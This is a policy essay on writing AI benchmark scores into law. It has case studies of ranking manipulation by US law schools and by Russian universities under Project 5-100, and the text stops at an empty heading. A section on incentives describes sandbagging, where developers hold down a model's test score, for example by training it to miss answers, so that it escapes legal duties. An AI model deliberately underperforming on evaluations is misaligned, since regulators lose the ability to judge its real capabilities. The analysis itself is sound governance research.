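# When AI benchmark scores become legal thresholds

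## Benchmarks, rankings and legal thresholds

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have sought to place extra duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. These duties include reporting to a government agency, evaluating what a model can do, and monitoring incidents after its release. Any such rule has to state which models it covers. "Frontier model" is a common label for the most capable general-purpose models of their time, but it does not specify how capable a model must be to qualify. The Institute for Law & AI points out in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that without a definition, some companies would do more than the law requires out of caution, while others would accidentally do too little and face punishment.

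One answer is to test the models. Developers already run them on standard tests and publish the results, so a legislature could write a test score, or a model's rank among its rivals, into the definition. Results that now inform researchers and customers would then also determine which companies owe duties to the state. Experience with other scores and rankings gives some reason to doubt that they would remain good measures.

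### What the tests measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, describes one well-known benchmark, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), as a suite of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. An invented question in the same style would be: "Which planet has the shortest year? (A) Venus (B) Mars (C) Mercury (D) Jupiter." A model earns a point only if it answers C. Its score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly, so a model that gets 903 out of 1,000 right scores 90.3%. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%.

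The decimal point suggests more precision than the test has. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of a score near 90% is about one percentage point (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), so two equally able models could land on opposite sides of a 90% line by chance. The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, time and repeated attempts. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler note in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that slight changes in the wording of a prompt can produce large differences in a model's output.

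A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by benchmark score or by users' votes. As with university rankings, a ranking body, usually a private organisation, chooses the criteria and publishes the order. Rank is relative, so an unchanged model can fall from second to ninth when seven better ones appear.

Some definitions of frontier AI rely on this kind of relative standing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either conventional benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) quotes that definition and proposes a similar one, covering models and systems whose results on a wide range of general benchmarks are at most a year behind the best available. Such a definition adjusts as the field advances, whereas a fixed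 threshold of 90% might cover three models one year and thirty the next. However, it also makes a developer's legal position depend partly on what its competitors release.

### How a score enters law

A legal threshold is a value above or below which a legal duty, right or payment applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, describes such thresholds as simple decision rules that compare a quantity with a set value and subject anything above it to more scrutiny. Thresholds are common in American law. Banks with $250 billion or more in consolidated assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, while businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties. The accessible parts of products for children aged 12 and under may contain no more than 100 parts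 per million of lead.

The limit on lead in toys is the closest analogue to a benchmark threshold because a laboratory tests the product itself, and the California working group draws that parallel. But a model's score depends on how hard the tester tries to elicit its capabilities, while the amount of lead in a toy doesn't depend on the laboratory's effort. When the developer runs the test, it also decides how much effort to put into elicitation.

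A score can enter law in three ways, which differ in how much depends on the exact number. The strictest is an automatic trigger, where crossing a threshold imposes a duty without further judgement. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used such a trigger, though it was based on computing power instead of a test result. Until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the order's reporting duties covered general-purpose models whose training had taken more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Trump later revoked the order.

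A rebuttable presumption is softer, in that the number decides the matter unless the regulated company can show otherwise. The EU AI Act takes roughly this approach to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the class whose providers bear the heaviest duties. In the European Commission's text of the Act, Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", but Article 52 lets the provider argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk.

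A benchmark score may instead be one of several factors in an official's decision, with no single result deciding the outcome. The European Commission can also designate a systemic-risk model on its own initiative, using criteria that include benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of users.

These choices affect how much a company gains by shifting its score. Suppose duties begin automatically at 90%. The developer of the model that got 903 of 1,000 questions right would avoid all those duties if the model got four more wrong. If an official weighs several factors instead, those four answers matter much less, because the official has no reason to treat 89.9% and 90.3% differently. However, the developer then cannot work out in advance whether the duties will apply.

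Who does the measuring also matters. The California working group cites earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a law may fail if companies alone determine whether it covers them, because so many conclude that it does not. The group lists risk evaluation results among the quantities that outsiders may be able to check, since a second tester can repeat the evaluations.

### Why lawmakers count computation instead

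Most lawmakers who have set a numerical threshold for AI models have set a compute threshold, which is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computer chips perform in training a model. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. The California working group called training compute "by far the most common metric" for thresholds in AI policy as of 2025, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate models after training, still treats compute thresholds as the existing regime.

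Two values recur: the EU's 10^25 operations (ten million billion billion) and the American order's 10^26, which is ten times as large. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described the American figure in July 2025 as a standard for additional scrutiny. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a single training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, excluding staff and experiments.

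The case for counting operations starts with scaling laws, which are statistical relationships between the compute used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors. Models trained with more compute tend to make smaller errors, and models that make smaller errors tend to be better at practical tasks. Compute predicts danger even less reliably, and Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call it "a very crude proxy for risk".

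Heim and Koessler favor training compute mostly for practical reasons. A developer can easily calculate it from the model's design and the amount of data. It can do so before training starts, so a law can require precautions, such as protection against theft, during training itself. Companies that rent out computing power can check the total without seeing the model or its data. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game because, with a given training method, a developer that uses less of it gets a weaker model.

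Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, and a benchmark score measures that more directly than compute does. But nobody can test a model until it exists, and specialists disagree about which tests are adequate. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute as an easy first filter, then capability tests to decide which safety measures a model needs. The California working group is more sceptical of compute and would also limit it to initial screening, if lawmakers use it at all. The drafters of a law that starts from compute may therefore still want test results at the next step.

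### Two laws about measures

The standard warning about using a statistic this way comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities gave up direct limits on bank lending and relied on interest rates to control the money supply. The argument for the change rested partly on research by Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England economist, who had found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the relationship for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, broke down within a couple of years. He thought the change of policy explained much of the failure. Banks now competed so hard for large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money back in a bank. That raised the measured quantity of money, though the borrowers had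 bought nothing with it.

The relationship for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, held up. Goodhart noticed the same pattern in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, where the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred measure. He turned this into what he called a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia. Goodhart's law, in his wording, is that when a government tries to use an observed statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the more familiar version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

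Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the 1970s, holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a programme in Texarkana that paid teaching contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the children the answers to particular questions on the final test. This made the scores less useful as evidence of learning and the lessons worse.

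Both laws are generalisations from limited evidence. Goodhart drew his from a few turbulent years in banking, and Campbell conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Campbell's wording is more useful for judging legal thresholds because it implies that distortion is likely to be greater where more depends on the number. It also allows for exceptions, and Campbell thought the census and the cost-of-living index had stayed relatively free of the problem.

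### Reasons to score high and reasons to score low

Most of the familiar examples involve an upward incentive, meaning that people want the number to go up. A high place in a university ranking brings applicants, and where governments have tied rankings to law, it can also bring the university public money or its graduates a visa. Sociologists use the word reactivity for when people and institutions change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. The change can be a real improvement, or it can be gaming, which means changing the score without a matching change in the quality it is meant to measure.

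A benchmark threshold would give AI developers an incentive to score low, since a model's score would bring legal duties only if it reached the threshold. Heim and Koessler raise the possibility that a developer could adjust its result on a particular benchmark "to avoid regulation" while leaving the model's abilities largely intact. AI researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". Campbell had heard rumours of something similar in schools, with staff giving the test at the start of a programme in a way that kept scores low, so that later gains would look larger.

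Dishonestly lowering a benchmark score is probably easier than raising one. A developer can lower a score by allowing the model less time or fewer tools, or by training it to get some answers wrong, whereas raising one requires something the developer may not have, such as the test questions in advance. A falsely low score is also harder to challenge. A high score obtained under fair conditions shows that a model can do the tasks, but a low score may mean only that nobody got the model to do them. Heim and Koessler likewise warn that proving the absence of a capability is difficult.

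AI developers still have strong reasons to score high. Customers compare models by their published results, and investors want evidence that a company is keeping up with its rivals. A developer that held its score down to escape a legal duty would make its product look weaker. Which incentive is stronger depends on the cost of the duties and on whether the law relies on the tests that customers watch. If it does, a low score loses sales. If the law relies on a separate test whose results customers never see, a company can do well on the public test and badly on the legal one, and the commercial incentive does little to stop it from holding down its legal score.

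The cases below start with university rankings, first without legal force and then as a basis for state funding and visas. The later cases are a commercial AI leaderboard, the American limits on chip exports, and the European and American rules and proposals that refer to AI benchmarks. The rankings and the leaderboard show what people do to score high, and the chip limits show what companies do to stay under a legal line. The AI rules are too new to have much of a record, but they can be judged against these earlier cases.

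## US law schools and the U.S. News ranking

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. Its ranking has no direct legal force. The American Bar Association (ABA), the lawyers' professional body, decides which schools to accredit, and graduates of the lowest-ranked accredited school can take the licensing exam (the "bar") just as Yale's can. Even so, to move up the ranking, schools changed whom they admitted, how they spent their money and what their staff worked on. Their experience provides a baseline for how a score can change behavior before any law refers to it.

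Law schools were unusually exposed to the U.S. News ranking. U.S. News ranked only the top 25 or 50 schools in medicine, business and engineering, but from its 1992 edition it included every accredited law school. Other publishers also ranked law schools, but administrators agreed that none of their rankings mattered nearly as much.

### The formula

The weights below come from the early 2000s, when sociologists were studying the ranking. *Fear of Falling* (Sauder and Espeland, 2007) describes the formula in detail. The Law School Admission Test (LSAT) is scored from 120 to 180.

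| Category | Measure | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation (40%) | Survey of law school academics | 25% |
| | Survey of practising lawyers and judges | 15% |
| Selectivity (25%) | Median LSAT score of entering students | 12.5% |
| | Median undergraduate grades | 10% |
| | Share of applicants accepted | 2.5% |
| Job placement (20%) | Employed nine months after graduation | 12% |
| | Employed at graduation | 6% |
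| | Bar exam pass rate | 2% |
| Faculty resources (15%) | Teaching, library and support spending per student | 9.75% |
| | Student–faculty ratio | 3% |
| | Other spending per student, mainly financial aid | 1.5% |
| | Books in the library | 0.75% |

U.S. News put each measure on a common scale, applied the weights, added up the points and rescaled the totals so that the top school got 100. If Yale had the top total of 22 points and Alabama had 10.4, Alabama's published score would be 10.4 ÷ 22 × 100, or 47.3. Until 2003 the magazine gave numerical ranks to about 50 schools and sorted the rest into three lower tiers.

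The official weights understate the importance of the LSAT. In a 1998 study for the Association of American Law Schools, Stephen Klein and Laura Hamilton found that the median LSAT score alone could account for 90% of the differences in rank. Schools with high-scoring students also tend to have good reputations and job placement, so the LSAT partly reflects those other measures, and raising the median alone wouldn't necessarily have 90% of the effect of improving everything. But an admissions office could change the median within a year, whereas a reputation takes much longer to build.

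Sauder and Lancaster reconstructed schools' total scores in *Do Rankings Matter?* (2006) and found that they roughly followed a bell curve, with many schools crowded near the middle. The cut-offs between tiers fell there, so a tiny change in a school's total could move it to another tier. About 68% of the numerically ranked schools changed rank in a typical year, mostly because of differences too small to be statistically meaningful.

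### How the ranking changed the schools

Sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder did the main study of how the ranking affected law schools. For *Fear of Falling*, they conducted 140 in-depth interviews, averaging 45 minutes, with people in legal education, including 37 current or former deans, admissions staff, careers staff and professors. The interviews covered 70 of roughly 200 accredited schools, and half took place at seven schools that the researchers studied closely. They also spoke briefly with 93 prospective students, interviewed 30 business school administrators for comparison, followed an online forum for applicants and analysed 218 press articles. Their later book, *Engines of Anxiety*, draws on more than 200 interviews, according to Higher Ed Dive.

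Another 2007 article, Espeland and Sauder's *Rankings and Reactivity*, explains the schools' reactions with two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people make a belief true by acting on it. Suppose a school drops a tier by chance. Strong applicants take this as a sign of decline and go elsewhere, so the next class has lower test scores, which keeps the school in the lower tier. An administrator whose school had fallen to the third tier described this as a vicious circle, with both students and employers asking why they should choose a third-tier school.

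The other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning unlike qualities into amounts of the same thing. The formula converts a library, a graduate's job and a professor's opinion into points. Readers can then easily see that one school is five places above another, and they may stop asking what that difference consists of. Qualities outside the formula get less attention. Law deans complained that U.S. News left out the quality of teaching, the diversity of students and the cost of the degree.

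Espeland and Sauder grouped the effects under resources, work and gaming. Schools redirected resources most clearly by spending more on merit scholarships to attract applicants with high LSAT scores, and several admissions officers said the money came from scholarships for students in financial need. Schools also sent brochures to the academics and lawyers who filled in the reputation survey. One dean said a fairly modest magazine cost over $100,000 a year plus a full-time employee. Many recipients threw these mailings away unread, but deans were afraid to stop sending them in case a few respondents noticed.

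The ranking also changed jobs at law schools. Careers offices had mainly advised students, but now spent more of their time finding out whether each graduate had a job, because a missing answer could lower the placement figure. Admissions officers had less freedom to take a promising applicant with a poor test score. Every dean in the study hired within the previous three years said the school's rank had come up in the job interview.

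Schools often gamed the ranking by exploiting the exact definition of a measure. U.S. News counted full-time professors who were teaching in the autumn, so some schools pressed professors to take leave in the spring, even though the student–faculty ratio made up only 3% of the score. Some schools briefly hired their own unemployed graduates. This worked because U.S. News counted any job, full-time or part-time, in law or outside it, according to KU Law's *Changes to US News Employment Calculation Fail to Provide Necessary Nuance*. A few weeks of work in the library could therefore count the same as a long-term job at a law firm.

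These interviews are good evidence that such practices existed, but much weaker evidence of how common they were. The researchers chose schools and people for variety, not at random, and asked interviewees to suggest other people to interview. Few interviewees admitted that their own school gamed the ranking, but many accused rival schools of doing so. To guard against rumour, Sauder and Espeland described only tactics that were publicly documented, that interviewees reported at their own schools, or that came with several specific examples. They had no direct measure of whether teaching got worse.

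### What applicants and schools gained

U.S. News justified its ranking as consumer information, arguing in 1990 that it was easier to compare CD players than professional schools. Before then, applicants relied mostly on advisers, personal contacts and guidebooks that described schools in words. The ranking gave them test scores, job placement and bar results in a form they could compare, for the price of a magazine.

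Some administrators thought the ranking had improved the schools. One dean said colleagues could no longer boast about their programmes without evidence, and credited U.S. News with making schools work harder to find graduates jobs. Others who disliked the ranking admitted that they were now keeping better track of graduates and asking why students failed the bar exam. New deans used the ranking to win support for changes they already wanted. The legal scholar Russell Korobkin argued that the ranking's accuracy was relatively unimportant. He thought its main value was in helping the best students and the best employers find one another, which works as long as both groups use the same list.

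Fewer than 5% of the administrators in Sauder and Espeland's study thought the ranking had been good for legal education, even though the researchers had deliberately looked for supporters. But administrators have to answer for their school's rank, so their hostility doesn't show that the ranking was bad for students. Like much of the evidence of harm, the evidence of improvement is weak because it comes from what a few deans said about their own schools.

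A comparison with business schools suggests that some of the harm came from having a single dominant ranking. Several publications rank business schools, and their rankings often differ. Business school deans also reported gaming and redirected spending, but said that a small fall in one ranking mattered less because they could point to another.

### How far applicants follow the ranking

Law schools feared losing applicants if they fell in the ranking. Sauder and Lancaster tested whether this happened, using admissions data from 1996 to 2003. Their model compared each school with itself over time, which controlled for anything that stayed the same, such as its location or long-standing reputation. It also adjusted for the school's size and for national changes in the number of applications.

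Among the numerically ranked schools, moving up one place brought nearly 19 more applications, an increase of about 1% for a school with 1,900 applicants. It also raised the share of applicants with an LSAT score of 160 or more by 0.13 percentage points, and the share of admitted students who enrolled by 0.18 points. The effect of a single place is small, but schools sometimes moved many places at once.

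Wisconsin's law school fell from 23rd to 43rd in 1997, and its applications then dropped from 1,915 to 1,536. The average top-tier school lost 9% of its applications over the same period, and at that rate Wisconsin would have lost about 170 anyway. The fall in rank might explain the remaining loss of roughly 210 applications, or about ten for each place. The model doesn't fully rule out other causes, because a school that really was getting worse might lose both rank and applicants.

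Sauder and Lancaster also tested whether the rankings were a self-fulfilling prophecy. They found that each extra percentage point of high-scoring applicants later raised a school's rank by about half a place. By their other estimate, a ten-place fall would reduce the share of high scorers by 1.3 points, which would later lower the school's rank by about another 0.6 of a place. By this route, at least, the effect of a fall shrinks rather than grows. A school on the border between two tiers could still suffer more, since a fraction of a place might be enough to move it down a tier.

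Evidence on other audiences is mixed. In *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, Stake and Alexeev found that the rankings affected applicants and the academics and lawyers who answered the reputation surveys, especially for lower-ranked schools. If survey respondents rate a school poorly because it ranked low last year, the new ranking partly reflects the old one. An earlier study by Richard Schmalbeck found that a fall in rank did not lower a school's reputation score the following year. Stake and Alexeev found no sign that the rankings affected the salaries employers paid or the share of graduates they hired, although several deans had believed that employers responded to the rankings.

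Later work on applicants suggests a smaller effect. Credit Slips' *Law School Rankings* (2022) describes a study of all law school applications from 1989 to 2017, which found that applicants cared about rank mainly at the very top, for schools such as Harvard, Stanford and Yale. Above the Law's *Students Just Don't Care About U.S. News Law School Rankings Anymore* (2024) reports that the law professors Brian Frye and Christopher Ryan compared changes in rank with changes in students' choices the following year. They found only weak correlations, and the two often moved in opposite directions. Such correlations are cruder than Sauder and Lancaster's model, and applicants in the 1990s had fewer other sources of information, so both results could be right. But schools that spent heavily to gain two or three places probably got less for their money than they thought.

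### The part-time loophole

The longest-running contest between U.S. News and the schools concerned part-time students. Until 2009 the magazine counted only full-time entrants when it calculated median LSAT scores and grades, which together made up 22.5% of the ranking formula. A school could therefore raise its median without attracting better students, by offering weaker applicants places in its part-time programme. For example, if five applicants have LSAT scores of 156, 158, 160, 162 and 164, the median is 160. If the two with the lowest scores enter part-time, the full-time median is 162.

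LawFuel, a legal news site, reported that some part-time students took almost as many courses as full-time students and then transferred to the full-time programme in their second year, when U.S. News no longer counted their entrance scores. The school received their tuition fees without hurting its ranking. A professor who had chaired admissions at a top-50 school told Sauder and Espeland that his school had moved 30 students this way.

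National figures are consistent with this, but don't show how much of the change was gaming. The law professor Bill Henderson counted students at 174 schools in the autumns of 1991 and 2006. TaxProf Blog's *Henderson* (2008) reports that the number of part-time students rose by 1,343, or 23.3%, while full-time students fell by 185. That is about eight more part-time students per school on average. Some part-time students surely wanted to study in the evenings while working, and enrolment totals don't distinguish them from students whom schools had steered into part-time study.

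In mid-2008 U.S. News proposed to close the loophole by counting part-time students as well. Its announcement, reproduced in Touro Law CSO's *Those US News Rankings* (2008), relied on what "many people" had told the magazine about schools with part-time programmes. Many deans objected. An associate dean at the University of Connecticut said the change would catch the worst offenders but also punish programmes that had existed for decades. Such programmes often served working adults and minority students, whose test scores were lower on average. According to ABA Journal's *U.S. News Considers Counting Part-Timers in Law School Rankings*, the law professor Tom Bell calculated that Connecticut and Southern Methodist University might have dropped out of the top 50 had U.S. News already counted part-time students.

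U.S. News adopted the change in the ranking it published in April 2009. *New Law School Rankings* (Turley, 2009) reports that U.S. News said some part-time programmes existed only for ranking purposes. The most visible drop was at George Washington University's law school, which fell from 20th to 28th. Its dean blamed the new rule, since the school had a large evening programme whose students scored one or two points lower on the LSAT. Robert Morse, who ran the ranking, told The GW Hatchet, the university's student newspaper, that weak job placement had also contributed and that he did not think the school had been gaming the system.

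By October 2009 the school had admitted significantly fewer evening students in response. In The GW Hatchet's *Law school drop in ranking prompts admissions change* (2009), a senior dean called this "a very simple way" of dealing with the problem. The school also hired six professors, which would improve its student–faculty ratio. The ranking doesn't explain every closure of an evening programme. Hofstra and Pace later closed theirs, but both cited falling enrolment, and Pace said employers had cut back their support for employees studying law.

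U.S. News still did not count the entrance scores of students who transferred from other law schools, as a George Washington official pointed out in a later GW Hatchet article. A school could therefore admit a small first-year class with high scores and fill the empty seats with transfer students a year later. AALS's *George Washington University Law School Enrolls Smaller Class Size for Fall 2017* (2017) reports that the school reduced its intake by about 9% that year to stop another slide in the ranking.

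Schools also gamed the figure for graduates' jobs. When a school did not report how many students had jobs at graduation, U.S. News estimated the number. Schools with poor figures worked out that the estimate would be higher than their actual figure. ABA Journal's *After a Blogger Questions 'Rankings Malpractice,' US News Makes a Secret Change* reports that 74 schools left the figure out in one edition, nearly double the number in 2005. U.S. News changed how it estimated the figure and kept the details secret. Morse later said that gaming was also why the magazine had stopped publishing so much detail about its formula, according to Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Disclosing Less Due To Gaming*.

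A private magazine like U.S. News can rewrite its formula every year and keep part of it secret, both of which would usually be harder for a legislature. U.S. News could change its rules without anyone's consent, but it still took almost two decades to close the part-time loophole.

### False data

Some schools lied about their LSAT scores. In 1995 U.S. News compared the median scores that schools had sent it with those they had sent the ABA. It found that 29 schools had given the magazine a figure one to four points higher, and it printed their names. There were 13 such schools the following year and none after that. U.S. News then began taking the scores directly from the ABA. Sauder and Espeland concluded in 2007 that this kind of deception was no longer feasible, because a school would not risk its accreditation by lying to the ABA, its accreditor.

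Villanova University's law school disclosed in 2011 that it had knowingly given the ABA false LSAT scores and grades for several years, and the ABA publicly censured it. Investigators found the same year that the University of Illinois law school had misreported data for six of the ten entering classes they examined. For the class that entered in 2011, the school had published a median LSAT score of 168 when the true figure was 163. The admissions dean resigned, and in 2012 the ABA censured the school and fined it $250,000. Also in 2012, the Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT and holds the original scores, began to certify schools' figures. This check was much stronger than the old one, which had only compared two reports from the same school.

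The harshest punishment came at a business school. Temple University's online MBA ranked first in U.S. News for four years in a row, helped by false data. In one year the school reported that all its new students had taken the standard business school admissions test, when only about a fifth had. A federal jury convicted the former dean, Moshe Porat, of wire fraud and conspiracy in November 2021, and a judge sentenced him in 2022 to 14 months in prison and a $250,000 fine. No law governed the ranking itself, so prosecutors relied on general fraud law, arguing that Porat had deceived students and donors to get their money.

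An outsider can sometimes catch a false figure, as happened at Columbia University. Columbia ranked second among American universities when Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, published an analysis of its data in February 2022. The university had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus checked the public course directory and concluded that the true share was far lower. Columbia later admitted to errors and gave a figure of about 57%, and U.S. News dropped it to 18th place. Thaddeus could check the figure only because class sizes were public. The deceptions at Villanova and Illinois lasted for years partly because outsiders can't look up students' test scores.

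### The withdrawals of 2022

Law deans had long protested against the ranking. In 2005, 173 of 181 signed a letter condemning it, and the letter went to everyone who registered for the LSAT, but their schools kept sending data to U.S. News. Some schools had refused in the early years, but they fell in the ranking because U.S. News replaced the missing figures with low estimates. Dental schools had boycotted successfully by acting together.

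In November 2022 Yale, which had ranked first every year, said it would stop supplying data to U.S. News. Harvard followed the same day, and more than 40 law schools eventually joined them. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, said the formula penalised schools that paid for their graduates to work in public-interest jobs, because it gave those jobs little credit. She also objected that the weight on test scores and grades pushed schools to spend scholarship money on high scorers instead of students in need. Admissions officers had told Sauder and Espeland the same thing 15 years earlier.

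U.S. News kept ranking the schools that withdrew, but changed its formula to rely on data that schools must publish for the ABA and on its own reputation surveys. In the ranking of May 2023, the combined weight of test scores and grades fell from 20% to 9%, and that of reputation from 40% to 25%. The weight of employment ten months after graduation rose from 14% to 33%, and that of bar exam results from 3% to 25%. U.S. News also dropped spending per student, which had rewarded expensive schools, and gave full credit for school-funded public-interest jobs. Yale, which had submitted no data, tied with Stanford for first place.

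The new weights reward results that matter more directly to students. They also tempt schools to dismiss students who seem likely to fail the bar exam, because a school can raise its pass rate that way as well as by teaching better. Job and exam results vary from year to year, and Frye and Ryan argue in the *Indiana Law Journal* that recent changes to the formula made the ranking more volatile. In 2024 U.S. News began averaging two years of job and exam results, which reduces the swings but makes real improvements take longer to show.

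Tipping the Scales' *Law School Rankings Have Little Impact on Applicants' Choices, Study Finds* reports that Frye and Ryan think schools can now safely ignore the ranking because applicants do. But most schools still took part in April 2026, although many of them acknowledged the ranking's flaws, according to advisers to law applicants quoted in Above the Law's *U.S. News Rankings Lose Prestige, Retain Iron Grip On Legal Academia's Soul* (2026). The boycott led U.S. News to change its formula, but in 2025 it was still ranking the schools that had withdrawn, using public data.

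## Russian university funding tied to world rankings

The Russian state tied university funding to world rankings, whereas U.S. News could influence American law schools only through the people who read its ranking. On 7 May 2012, President Vladimir Putin signed Decree No. 599, which instructed the government to get at least five Russian universities into the top 100 of a world ranking by 2020. He also wanted Russian authors to produce 2.44% of the papers in Web of Science, a database of academic journals, by 2015. A government resolution of March 2013 set out the support for universities, according to South Ural State University, which later took part. The programme was called Project 5-100, after the target of five universities in the top 100.

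### The target and the money

The government chose the participating universities by competition. A special international council picked the first 15 in July 2013, according to *'We've Started the Procedure of Staff Renewal'*, an account by one of the winners, the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. Six more joined after a second competition in 2015. Moscow State University and St Petersburg State University already had their own development programmes and did not take part.

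The extra money was worth up to 20% of a participant's annual budget. The Moscow Times' *Program to Get Russian Universities Into Global Top 100 Faces Setback* (2015) gives the first year's total as 9 billion roubles. The government planned 12 billion for 2015 but cut this to 10 billion, then worth $200 million. *Trends in Russian research output indexed in Scopus and Web of Science* (Moed, Markusova and Akoev, 2018) puts the overall allocation at 44 billion roubles.

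Each year officials evaluated the universities' progress in the rankings and used the results to divide the next year's money. In 2018 they sorted the participants into three groups. A university in the top group received 780 million roubles and one in the bottom group 100 million, a difference of roughly $11 million. Rank was one indicator among several, so losing a few places did not cost a university a fixed sum. Still, Russian rectors had a much more direct reason to worry about rankings than American law deans, whose schools might lose a few dozen applicants after a drop.

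The project's leaders said that rank was only a means. A deputy minister wrote in Times Higher Education's *Push for the top* that the primary aim was a "deep transformation" of the universities, with rankings as indicators of progress. Sokolov (2026), in *Assessing the impact of the "5-100 Project"*, reports that Andrei Volkov, one of the project's originators, regarded the ranking target as a necessary evil. Volkov wanted Russian universities to compete internationally, and a place in a ranking expressed that goal in terms officials could understand.

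Sokolov also explains why such a target might work. If officials choose the indicators well, the easiest way for a university to look like a world-class research university should be to become one. Policymakers who use any score hope for much the same result, which depends on there being no easier way to get the score.

The project missed its target. The only Russian university in the top 100 of the QS World University Rankings for 2021 was Moscow State, which had not taken part. *Project "5 in 100"* (Chernova and Khalin, 2021), a study of how the state managed the programme, concluded that it had not achieved its goals.

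The decree did not name a particular ranking, which left some room for argument. *Prevalence of Potentially Predatory Publishing in Scopus on the Country Level* (2020) notes this and calls it unclear whether the project had succeeded. Some years before the deadline, the rector of the Higher School of Economics told Putin that five universities had entered the top 100 in various subjects, according to HSE's *Over the Last Two and a Half Years Five Russian Universities*. A university can do that with one strong department, so this was a much easier goal than the one most people thought the decree had set.

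### More papers, but which papers?

The number of Russian papers in Scopus, another large database of academic journals, rose from 30,801 in 2008 to 62,406 in 2017. Those totals cover the whole country and begin five years before the 5-100 project, and some of the rise may reflect journals that Scopus added. But Times Higher Education's *Is Russia's 5-100 Project working?* reports that output per academic at the participating universities pulled quickly ahead of that at other ranked Russian universities, passing Brazil's level and almost reaching India's.

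The rector of the Higher School of Economics told Putin that the participating universities' international publications had grown by 50 to 300%. He added that the universities had previously not known how to present their results favourably and had now learned to do so. A physicist who sends the same work to a journal included in the publication databases, instead of a Russian journal outside them, adds a paper to the count without doing any more physics. Foreign scientists may benefit from finding the paper more easily, but the increase overstates how much the research has changed.

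Some of the extra papers went to weak journals. Every participating university had to increase its number of papers in Web of Science or Scopus each year, and papers in weak journals counted towards the total. *Prevalence of Potentially Predatory Publishing in Scopus on the Country Level* tracked journals that critics suspected of taking authors' money without properly reviewing their work. Within a few years of the project's launch, papers in such journals surged at some participating universities, and the practice soon spread to others.

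Fraud was also a problem in Russia at the time, though it is hard to say how much of it the project caused. *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021), a study of a Russian business that sold authorship of papers, describes how a commission of the Russian Academy of Sciences examined 2,528 papers with plagiarism or obscure co-authorship in 541 Russian journals. The investigation covered the whole country, where many universities outside the project had also adopted publication targets. Sokolov reports that the state's auditor, the Accounts Chamber, singled out Kazan Federal University, a participant in the project, for imitating research activity. The auditor's data also showed substantial growth that was undoubtedly genuine.

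Critics thought the programme had mostly produced imitation. One of them, Trubnikova (2020), analysed it in *Project 5-100* as a case of institutional corruption. Sokolov distinguishes imitation from optimisation and transformation. A university imitates research if it buys space in predatory journals. It optimises if it hires a few productive scientists on high salaries and leaves everyone else alone. It transforms itself only if research becomes a normal part of most lecturers' work. Publication counts can rise in all three cases, so Sokolov looked for changes in things the government had not rewarded directly.

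A survey from October to December 2021, just after the project ended, covered 5,025 economists at Russian universities, including 598 at participating universities. Across the whole sample, the typical economist spent about 1,150 hours a year on teaching and related work, more than three quarters of a legal working year. If the participating universities had become research universities, their staff should have been teaching less than staff elsewhere. They did teach less, but only because of the Higher School of Economics, which had begun hiring outsiders and paying bonuses for publications long before the project. When its staff were excluded, classroom hours at participating universities did not differ significantly from those elsewhere.

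The same thing happened with most of Sokolov's other comparisons, including how universities recruited staff and whether economists saw themselves mainly as researchers. A few differences remained. Among economists at participants other than the Higher School of Economics, 13.6% had reviewed papers for foreign journals in the past year, compared with 8.2% at non-participants. Serious journals often ask their authors to review, so this suggests that the economists at participants had slightly more experience of publishing in them. But about two thirds of those economists thought it was practically impossible to publish in an international economics journal without paying, although most European economics journals charge authors nothing.

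Sokolov had no survey from before the project, so he cannot say how much any university changed. This matters less because the government picked universities with research potential, which should have looked better than the rest even if the project had done nothing. Surveying only economists is a more serious weakness. Eight of the participants were mainly technical universities, where managers had little reason to expect economists to improve the university's rank. Only 17.4% of the economists contacted replied. Even so, it would be odd for a university to have reformed its contracts and hiring without its economists noticing. Most participants probably became better at producing papers that counted, with some real research behind the increase, but changed the ordinary lecturer's job little.

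### Payments to the ranking company

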